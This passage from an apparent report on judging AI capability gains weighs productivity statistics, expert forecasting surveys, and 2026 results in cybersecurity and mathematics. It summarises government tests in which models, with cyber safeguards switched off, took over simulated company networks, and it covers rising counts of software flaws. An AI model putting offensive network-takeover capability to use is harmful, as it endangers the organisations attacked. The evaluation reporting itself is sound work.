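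### More code, but not as much more software

Company records avoid errors of memory, but they count things that AI can inflate. For example, a programmer told to submit twice as many changes can split each one in two.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that compared coding activity with software releases and downloads. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Much of the extra code evidently did not lead to more releases. It may have made each release larger, waited for review, or ended up in unfinished projects, and some of it may just be wordier. People have limited time to try new programs, so flat downloads don't show that the new ones are worse.

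In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that had adopted AI coding tools with those that had not yet. Coding became more productive, but the gains did not fully reach the firms' software output. For AI agents, which carry out longer jobs on their own, they attribute the shortfall to code review, where reviews took longer, included more comments and sent more changes back for revision.

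For example, if a feature takes 4 hours to write and 6 hours to plan, review and test, and AI cuts the writing to 1 hour, the total falls from 10 hours to 7. Writing is four times as fast, but the team can finish only 43% more features because the other work still takes 6 hours.

AI companies, which adopted the tools early, report the largest increases. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents had at least doubled how much Anthropic's researchers get done. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as it used to be, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Instead of counting lines, Epoch AI asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change to OpenAI's Codex program without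 AI. On a small but growing share of days, one person produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this measure. Longer working hours can't explain that, but the AI models might overestimate the time needed for long or elaborate code.

### The national figures

National statistics combine the effects of an AI capability gain with everything else in the economy, including spending on AI itself. The four largest US cloud companies planned about $325 billion of capital spending in 2025, according to figures that Zhang and colleagues cite, and most of that goes on data centres and their chips.

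Spending on data center construction can raise national output, but the increase is not evidence of a capability gain, because construction workers earn the same however capable the models turn out to be. Higher productivity among firms that use AI would be a better sign.

Flat productivity statistics, however, are only weak evidence against recent AI progress because, as noted earlier, they are slow to reflect changes. Measured national productivity may even fall while a useful technology spreads. Suppose a company's staff spend 5% of their time one year working out how to reorganize their jobs around AI. Statisticians count those hours as work but don't count the new way of working as output, so measured productivity falls by about 5%. The benefit appears only when the staff return to their normal work and do it faster.

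### Why output lags behind test scores

Three things could explain large gains on benchmarks but small ones in economic data. Checking, approval and other human work may have become bottlenecks. Firms may need years to adjust. Or the benchmarks may overstate how useful the models are.

There is some evidence for each explanation. Chen and Stratton's long reviews point to a bottleneck. So does *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which reports that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce. *Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026) supports slow adjustment. It draws on interviews at 58 client companies and found that the most valuable uses often required firms to reorganize jobs. Anthropic sells the AI being studied, and both of these explanations reflect better on it than the third does. The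 third also has support, since the maintainers rejected about half of the repairs that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

Some findings fit more than one explanation. If reviewers send back more AI-written changes, they are a bottleneck, but the code may also be worse than test scores suggested. Hong and colleagues propose an explanation in between, in which the models may really have improved, but much of the economic benefit may come only as their work becomes, task by task, good enough to use without fixing.

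The explanations do make different predictions, which suitable data could test:

| Test | Bottleneck | Slow adjustment | Overstated benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give some workers a newer model for the same task | Faster work on that task | Faster work on that task | Little difference |
| Add reviewers | Output rises sharply | Output rises a little | Reviewers find more faults |
| Keep the same model for two years | Output stays flat | Output keeps rising | Output stays flat |
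| Count faults in each piece of work as scores rise | Fewer faults | Fewer faults | No change |

METR's pilot is an example of the first test, and its result counts against the strongest version of the third explanation, at least for that task. Trials of the same design on contracts, designs or market research would provide more evidence, especially if experts judged the work without knowing which model had helped.

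The two-year test is the hardest to run, because companies that rent a model can't keep it that long. Developers typically stop serving a version after 16 months, according to Zhang and colleagues, and most customers switch to another model long before that. Firms such as Airbnb that run downloaded models on their own servers can keep them longer. If one of these firms kept a model unchanged for two years and its staff got more done with it each year, the improvement could not have come from a better model.

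## Expert judgement

A specialist can try a new model on the day of its release, long before productivity statistics could reflect its effects. Expert elicitation means collecting specialists' judgements in a structured way, usually as numbers or probabilities. Analysts use it to assess what a current model can do, as when a mathematician reads a model's proof and decides whether it contains a new idea. They also use it to forecast what later models will do. Someone who judges proofs well may still forecast poorly, because forecasting depends on knowing how fast models improve.

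People often mix evidence about current models with forecasts. In February 2026, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) quoted the mathematician Martin Hairer, who thought mathematics was "quite safe" because he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. His observation was evidence about the models of the day, but his claim that mathematics was safe was a forecast, and it did not hold up well. In November, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), the number theorist Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years.

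### Turning opinions into forecasts

A sound procedure starts with a question that has an observable answer. People could argue for years about whether AI has become "much better at mathematics", but they can check the highest score that a named organization has published by 31 December. However, strict wording can exclude events that many readers would expect to count. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a major government would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

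Each expert then writes down an estimate in private, so that the most senior person doesn't set everyone else's starting point. The organizer circulates the estimates and reasons without names, and the experts revise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this kind of repeated, anonymous feedback as the Delphi method. The reasons matter more than the numbers because they can give the panel new information. For example, one expert may know that a benchmark is about to change its harness. Experts who merely move towards the group's average add no information and make the panel look more certain than it is.

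The organizer then combines the revised estimates, often by taking the median. If five experts answer 20%, 25%, 30%, 40% and 95%, the median is 30%, but the 95% answer raises the mean to 42%.

The organizer scores the forecasts once the outcome is known. A common rule for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The organizer should also score a simple baseline, such as extending last year's trend. If the panel can't beat the baseline, the analyst could have used the baseline instead.

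### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament followed most of these steps between June and October 2022. It brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests. They worked in teams, exchanged reasons and competed for prizes. The organizers hoped that the two groups would converge on the size of various global risks, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that in most categories they did not.

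Some of the questions concerned AI tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the progress that actually occurred:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic multiple choice) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
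| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The questions were about how high or how soon, so unbiased forecasters should average roughly 50% over many of them. The experts averaged 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups underestimated progress, although the experts' 43.5% for QuALITY was close to the middle of their range. All four outcomes depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so the errors look more like one large mistake than four separate ones.

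The same forecasters overestimated progress in green technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain why they underestimated progress in AI. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

When the forecasts were scored, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. But the median did not beat simple trend extrapolation, and individuals did not beat a forecast of no change. Many of the 38 questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit simple rules, so this doesn't prove that a trend line would have predicted the AI results better. Still, an analyst who has a benchmark's history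 can already extrapolate its trend, so a panel is useful mainly if it can predict when that trend will break.

Participants' accuracy on these short-term questions also had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. A good record of predicting next year's test scores is therefore a weak reason to trust someone's forecast for 2050.

### Forecasts since 2025

The Institute has run a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, since June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

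The panel has also underestimated progress on benchmarks. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, on METR's time-horizon measure. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 18 days after the survey opened, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result covered more than four-fifths of the rise that experts expected over eight months.

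In 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter below 30%. The event has happened, so a forecast of 60% gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, while one of 30% gets 0.49. These scores don't reflect that it happened about 14 years before the deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that the panel also gave probabilities for 2027 and 2030. Those are a better test of whether the experts expected it this soon.

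A separate survey by the AI Digest asked 421 people at the start of 2025 to predict that year's results. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less, and they tended to expect rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes:

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
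| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Forecasters expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified, partly because some reasoned that developers work specifically to raise that score. They were right to consider this because the question was about the score, but a forecast that allows for training towards the test is not a forecast of capability. The error may also have more to do with the benchmark than with the models. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, but OpenAI's later audit implies that a model could fairly score no more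 than about 84%.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Respondents saw a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old, but the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure they saw. The same multiple of the correct figure would have been about $22 billion, so the old number accounts for roughly 40% of the error and underestimated growth accounts for the rest.

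Most forecasts of adoption and economic effects are for dates too far away to score. Murphy and colleagues' median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that in summer 2026 the median expert thought rapid AI progress would raise growth in advanced economies to 5% a year in 2050, from about 2% over the past two decades. Such forecasts combine guesses about capability, regulation, investment and politics, so even if one proved correct, it would be hard to attribute its success to any single guess.

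The organizers can misread the answers too. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" AI progress scenario by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the survey question was instead what percentage of the panel would choose the "rapid" description in 2030. An expert might think rapid progress has a 40% chance and that nearly everyone would recognize it if it happened. The most likely share of votes for "rapid" would then be close to zero, despite the 40% probability. The Institute corrected its wording, but nobody can tell which question each expert had in mind.

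### When experts repeat the benchmark

Experts read the same launch posts as everyone else, so an analyst who counts their opinions as new evidence may be counting a benchmark score twice. Suppose an analyst and an expert both start with even odds that a gain is real, and a benchmark jump doubles the odds to 2 to 1. The expert, who has seen only the jump, reports 67% confidence. If the analyst treats that report as independent evidence and doubles the odds again, the analyst's confidence rises to 80% without any new evidence.

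The analyst can ask the expert for two estimates of the odds that the gain is genuine. If the expert gave odds of 2 to 1 after reading the announcement and 6 to 1 after a week of using the model, the week's work tripled the odds. The analyst can then multiply their own odds by 3 and leave out the expert's earlier estimate.

Forecasting surveys tend to make experts depend on the same evidence, because the organizers show every respondent the latest benchmark scores. This is good practice for predicting the next score, but it makes the answers a poor check on whether the scores reflect real capability. Agreement between professions doesn't show that their judgements are independent either. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. The evidence may have been clear to all of them, or they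 may all have relied on the same few charts. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) proposes a record of evidence detailed enough to show which conclusions depend on a single measurement programme. Survey organizers could gather some of this information by asking each expert which one result, if withdrawn, would change their forecast most.

Hands-on trials provide more independent judgements, especially before any scores are public. In *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI*, seewoo5 (2026) recalls that about 35 mathematicians each brought one or two research-level problems to the 2025 FrontierMath Symposium in Berkeley. An expert who has written a new problem can't look up how a model did on it. However, the problems needed definite answers, which leaves out much of mathematics and favours the kind of question benchmarks already use.

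Blind comparison removes the influence of a model's reputation. The trials with professionals and software maintainers described earlier hid whether a person or a model had done the work. A tester can also hide which of two models is newer. Suppose a lawyer compares 20 pairs of contracts, one in each pair drafted by last year's model and the other by this year's, and prefers the newer model's draft 15 times. If the models were equally good, a result at least that favourable to the new one would occur only about 2% of the time. This small test can provide better evidence of a gain than the opinions of a hundred lawyers who have only read about it, though a preference for longer drafts could also explain the result.

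Panels of experts from outside AI help for a similar reason, if their members test the model on their own work. An economist could find an error that most programmers would miss in a model's analysis of a tax reform. But if asked to forecast a coding score, the same economist probably knows less than a programmer and has read the same news.

### What young mathematicians reported

*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports an autumn 2026 survey of 268 people in mathematics, where AI was advancing unusually fast. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs, from nearly 60 institutions. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them replied before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 solutions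 to open problems.

The career result is weak evidence of what the models can do, because people change their plans for many reasons. *Before the Exodus?* reports a survey of 916 young biomedical scientists after changes to US science funding in 2025. The share who thought they would probably stay in academia had fallen by 22 percentage points in six months, and it didn't take a new model to cause that fall. The mathematicians also worried about money. One feared that a university would buy a professor $2,000 worth of tokens instead of paying $40,000 a year for a postdoc. A university could do that if its administrators believed the model was good enough, even if it wasn't.

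Fear of AI can also grow faster than its effects. Prospects Luminate's *AI early career fears rise* (2026) reports that 13% of students and early-career workers had changed their plans because of AI, while most employers said AI was not yet a major cause of falling entry-level recruitment.

The mathematicians' survey has other limits. The question recorded the direction of a change but not its size, so someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 89% counts the same as someone who had decided to leave. The form spread through mailing lists and group chats, and people upset about AI may have been more likely to fill it in. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal "temperature check", not a rigorous scientific study.

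Experts' mood is a poor guide to a model's capability, because two people can agree that it proves theorems well and disagree about whether that is good news. An Understanding AI reporter spoke with more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia that summer for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* and was surprised to find many of them optimistic.

The written comments are more useful because some describe what happened when the respondent used AI. One respondent spent two weeks on a technical proof that turned out to be wrong, and AI immediately found a correct and much shorter one. Another tried AI on a small lemma. The answer was correct that the lemma was true, but it referred to published sources without producing any, and its proof was faulty. Neither comment names the model, so the results may differ because the respondents used different models.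 A survey designed to measure capability would record the model, the date, the task and how the respondent checked the answer.

Respondents' spending is also informative. Of the 181 who answered a question about subscriptions, 62% paid for one themselves. DeepTech reports that about 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on ChatGPT's most expensive version, and that more than half of those who used AI in their research did not enjoy it. People who pay for a tool they dislike probably find it useful, though some may pay only because they fear that AI gives their rivals an advantage.

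### How far to discount experts

Experts' records give good reason for caution. They have underestimated benchmark progress, and some individual forecasts have also been badly wrong. DeepTech reports that Terence Tao, the Fields Medal-winning mathematician, estimated that people and AI would together prove the Riemann hypothesis in about 2050. The proof came a month later. In surveys of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines will match human abilities has also moved, from 2061 to 2047 in a 2023 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* leaves open whether researchers were responding to evidence or following an old habit of placing the event 15 to 25 years away.

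Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, may distort even careful answers. When Murphy and colleagues asked about AI-assisted working hours, they showed respondents a current figure of 2%, which researchers later revised to about 4%. The median forecast was 18%, nine times the figure shown. If the experts had seen the revised figure, those who made their forecasts by multiplying the current figure would have answered about 37%, while those who considered which jobs AI could help with would still have answered 18%.

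Incentives can bias expert judgement in either direction. Leaders of AI companies, who need investors, predict human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029, much sooner than the median expert on the panel expects. A professor whose field is under threat may prefer to believe that the models lack real ideas. But experts with an interest in the answer can still be right. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew an earlier judgement that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so the new judgement should be checked against other evidence. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute had announced that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the institute's own benchmark.

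Most of these failures concern dates and rates, so they are much weaker grounds for ignoring experts' assessments of finished work. Programmers have misjudged how much AI speeds them up, so people's impressions of their own work also need checking. Benchmarks have answer keys because somebody already knew the answers, but nobody has one for a new theorem, an original legal argument or the design of a study. Expert judgement may be the only way to assess such work.

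In mathematics, computers can now do part of the experts' job by checking proofs. According to DeepTech, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to about 17 million lines of code, and a program confirmed every step before any person had understood the argument. The program can't tell whether a theorem matters or whether its proof contains an idea that others can use. Noga Alon, a leading mathematician, made a judgement of importance that no proof checker could when he called one of the problems that AI had solved "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, judge that models can produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, reports using AI to prove and formalize new theorems.

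These judgements are not fully independent, since mathematicians read the same announcements and talk to the same colleagues. Baker's report carries extra weight because it comes from first-hand use. An analyst can discount Tao's predicted dates and still trust his reading of a proof, but that requires separate track records for forecasts and for assessments of proofs. So far researchers have mostly scored the forecasts.

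## Gains confirmed outside benchmarks: cybersecurity and mathematics

AI models made large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics in 2026, and evidence of these gains soon appeared outside benchmarks in both fields. The cybersecurity evidence comes from many imperfect sources whose errors only partly overlap. In mathematics, a single proof of an open problem can remove most of the doubt about whether the gains are real.

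### From hacking tests to simulated networks

Cybersecurity benchmarks often test whether a model can exploit a flaw in a program to make it do something its owner doesn't want. People have written about many older flaws online, so a high score may partly reflect memory. OpenAI checked for this when it launched GPT-6 Astra. On ExploitBench, which uses older flaws, Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. On a new version that OpenAI built from flaws of the previous three months, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%.

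Astra's 100% score was therefore a poor guide to how well it handles new flaws, though the new ones may also be harder. Its score fell on the new version, but its lead grew from 21.5 points to 33.5, with neither model near the maximum.

Testing on new flaws rules out most contamination, but OpenAI still chose the flaws, ran the test and published the result. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside company Irregular describes its tests on real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. The difficulty labels are only a rough guide, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

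*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers a test closer to a real attack. The institute builds simulated company networks that a model has to take over from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, is small and weakly defended, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute thinks would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute concluded the gains were not limited to one model family. An accident in one company's training data is therefore an unlikely explanation.

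The institute then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results that it published on 1 December:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

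Luck is an unlikely explanation for these results. A model with a 78% chance of taking over the network on each run would have only about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. But every run attacked the same network, so the repetition doesn't show how the models would do against a different one.

Earlier networks contained a weak path for models to find. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network had no deliberately planted route, so no intended solution could have leaked.

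The test conditions favoured the models, which the institute ran with their cyber safeguards switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Switching off the safeguards makes sense in a test of capability, but it means the result is weak evidence of what a member of the public could do with the model. The lack of defenders and the head start made the network easier to attack than a real one of the same design. If Sol had the same head start, though, the error can't explain why Sol always failed and its successors always succeeded.

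The institute has also had to raise its estimate of the rate of progress. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, which would nearly triple it in a year. By February, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which would mean a nearly sixfold increase in a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then did better than projected.

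### Flaws in real software

If models have become much better at finding flaws, people should be finding more of them in real software. Researchers and companies record new flaws in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker counted 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Tenable's *Why the approaching flood of vulnerabilities changes everything* cites an earlier projection of 59,000 for 2026, with 70,000 to 100,000 in other realistic scenarios. VulnCheck's count passed the top of that range with almost seven weeks of the year left.

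Most of the rise came after June. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* found evidence of first-time exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of the number published. That implies about 35,000 published flaws, or nearly 6,000 a month. The other 65,000 or so were published after June, at more than 14,000 a month.

Microsoft's monthly fixes rose at about the same time. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, cites figures from Cisco's Talos security researchers showing that Microsoft averaged about 100 fixes a month before June and released 1,415 in October. CyberScoop reports 206 for June and 622 for July. These flaws also enter the CVE catalogue, so Microsoft's figures are not a separate source, but they are harder to inflate because Microsoft has to accept that a flaw is real and then fix it.

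It is harder to say how much of the rise came from better models. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck credits AI-assisted searching with most of the new entries, but VulnCheck's first-half report attributes only 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery, about 3% of the half-year's total. Anthropic's search programme accounts for about 0.5% of the entries for the year to early November. People who find flaws don't always say which tools they used, so the true share may be much larger, but Bressers's estimate is based on expert judgement rather than a count.

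Even the flaws that AI did find aren't all evidence of a more capable model, because a thousand people running last year's model on old programs that nobody had checked for years would also find many. The Talos researchers expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. The number of new entries in the catalogue could then fall while models kept improving, so it is a poor measure of whether a gain lasts.

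### What attackers did

Discoveries of flaws have risen sharply, but exploited flaws have not yet risen as much. VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited flaws to published ones fell from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% a year later, and Cornelißen reports that it was still about 1.4% in November. Even at a steady ratio, the number of exploited flaws grows as more flaws are published. By Talos's figures, published flaws rose by 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37%. At the time of Microsoft's October release, attackers had exploited only one of the 1,415 flaws.

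These figures limit claims about harm more than about capability. Models may find flaws that attackers have no use for, and defenders may repair them first. The count of exploited flaws also lags. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) puts the median time from publication to known exploitation at 80 days, down from 120 in 2025, so many flaws published in the autumn and later exploited would not have appeared in the count by mid-November. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws attributed to AI, or 1.3%, which is close to the usual rate and suggests that AI was not finding only trivial flaws.

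A count of newly exploited flaws also misses AI-assisted attacks that use old ones. This may explain why two statements from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) seem to conflict. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise along with discoveries. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no new capability. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent.

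The NCSC's November report is weak evidence for the jump from Sol to Astra, because it attributes the lower cost largely to ready-made attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. In 2025, open models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones on cybersecurity tasks, and the AI Security Institute has since found a smaller gap. The autumn attacks are therefore better evidence of gains that the leading models made months earlier and cheaper models have now matched. Better attack software could also have caused some of the rise.

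The NCSC and the institute are not fully independent, because the NCSC reviewed the design of Zero Energy. Its December warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), adds no evidence to the institute's result where the warning relies on the same test. The November report adds evidence because it draws on incidents at real organizations.

No single artifact could easily have produced all of this evidence. Leaked ExploitBench answers would not add flaws to the CVE catalogue, and many new volunteers searching for flaws would not help a model take over Zero Energy. Together, the results are strong evidence that models have become much better at finding and exploiting flaws, but they don't show that models can defeat a well-defended company whose security staff are watching.

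### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems with definite answers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, they can take experts weeks to solve. The best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 13% in October. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* then reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

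The first and last of these scores come from different versions of the test. The original had 50 problems, 48 of them used for scoring. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). If models lost the point on all 19 of those problems, the highest possible score on the old version might have been only about 60%. Some of the rise after GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% may therefore come from repairs to the test. The errors can't explain most of the rise since July 2025, because a score of 5% means two or three correct answers, which is at most about a tenth of the sound problems.

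Astra solved 40 of the revised test's 41 private problems (97.6%), Claude Fable 5.1 solved 36, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 original scored problems, with solutions. This could have given its models an unfair advantage, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. The difference could be due to chance, but an advantage from that access should have produced the opposite pattern. Astra missed only one problem in total, so it missed at most one of the hidden ones.

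A model can answer a problem correctly without doing the mathematics its author had in mind. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two problems by the mathematician Jay Pantone that models solved validly, but with numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Another author thought that models failed on his problem because they made a plausible assumption and didn't try to prove it, as a proof would require.

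### Why a proof can't be a memorized answer

Nobody knows the answer to an open problem, so the answer can't be in a model's training data. The model can still use published methods, as mathematicians do, but it has to find an argument that nobody has written down. If it writes the argument in Lean, a language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, a program can check it. Polished writing or a lenient grader then can't get a flawed argument accepted.

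This makes a valid proof much stronger evidence than a rise in a typical score. Suppose a model that has really improved has a 10% chance of proving a certain open problem, while one that has only learned benchmark answers has a 0.1% chance. A proof then has a likelihood ratio of 100 and raises confidence in the gain from 50% to 99%. Six or seven independent sources, each with a ratio of 2, would raise it about as much. A failed attempt lowers confidence only to 47%, because even the improved model would usually fail.

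GPT-6 Astra's launch included new results about prime numbers. Mathematicians knew that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced that bound to 240. Astra helped reduce it to 186. It also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that had not changed for more than 80 years. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google had also reported advances.

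Companies usually announce their models' successes without saying how many problems the models attempted. To measure how often models succeed, Epoch AI asked the mathematician Thomas Bloom to choose 68 significant problems posed by Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the results for five models, which each had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two problems, and the other four solved none.

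A two-problem lead is small, but luck is unlikely to explain it. Including further attempts, Astra solved one of these problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, for less than $300 each time. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, it also solved three more. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total.

Astra solved 98% of the difficult problems with known answers and 3% of the open ones. The 3% probably understates its ability to find new mathematics, because it also had to write each proof in Lean. For one Erdős problem that an OpenAI model had solved earlier, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long.

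Larger results followed. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, with a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. In December, according to GeekRadar, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns whether certain four-dimensional spaces are the same.

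The character of the results may also have changed. In August, Epoch AI had the impression that mathematicians saw AI's insights as the kind people regularly have. Two months later, Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* quoted Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, as saying the AI proof introduced a completely new construction.

Even a correct proof can leave doubt about how much of the method a model found by itself. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies seeing that work and says Buckmaster's earlier prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced its model. The dispute doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

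A program also can't check whether a Lean statement matches the problem people care about. Epoch AI used AI to translate 18 of its 68 problems and acknowledges there may be errors. A proof by thousands of agents doesn't show that a single agent has improved, since an older model might have succeeded with the same budget. FrontierMath Erdős gives every model the same budget partly for this reason.

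### A real gain in some fields

The Claudiness component had already suggested that models can improve unevenly. GPT-6 Astra did so in Lee's breakdown, setting a record in mathematics (170) but trailing Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering (164 to 167). The leading score on the general index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. If points on the field indexes are comparable, the six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software scores represents about five months of progress.

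OpenAI's own launch results show how much the gain over GPT-5.6 Sol varied:

| Test | Field | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific computing | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench | Business software | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| MedChemBench | Medicinal chemistry | 47.4% | 49.3% |
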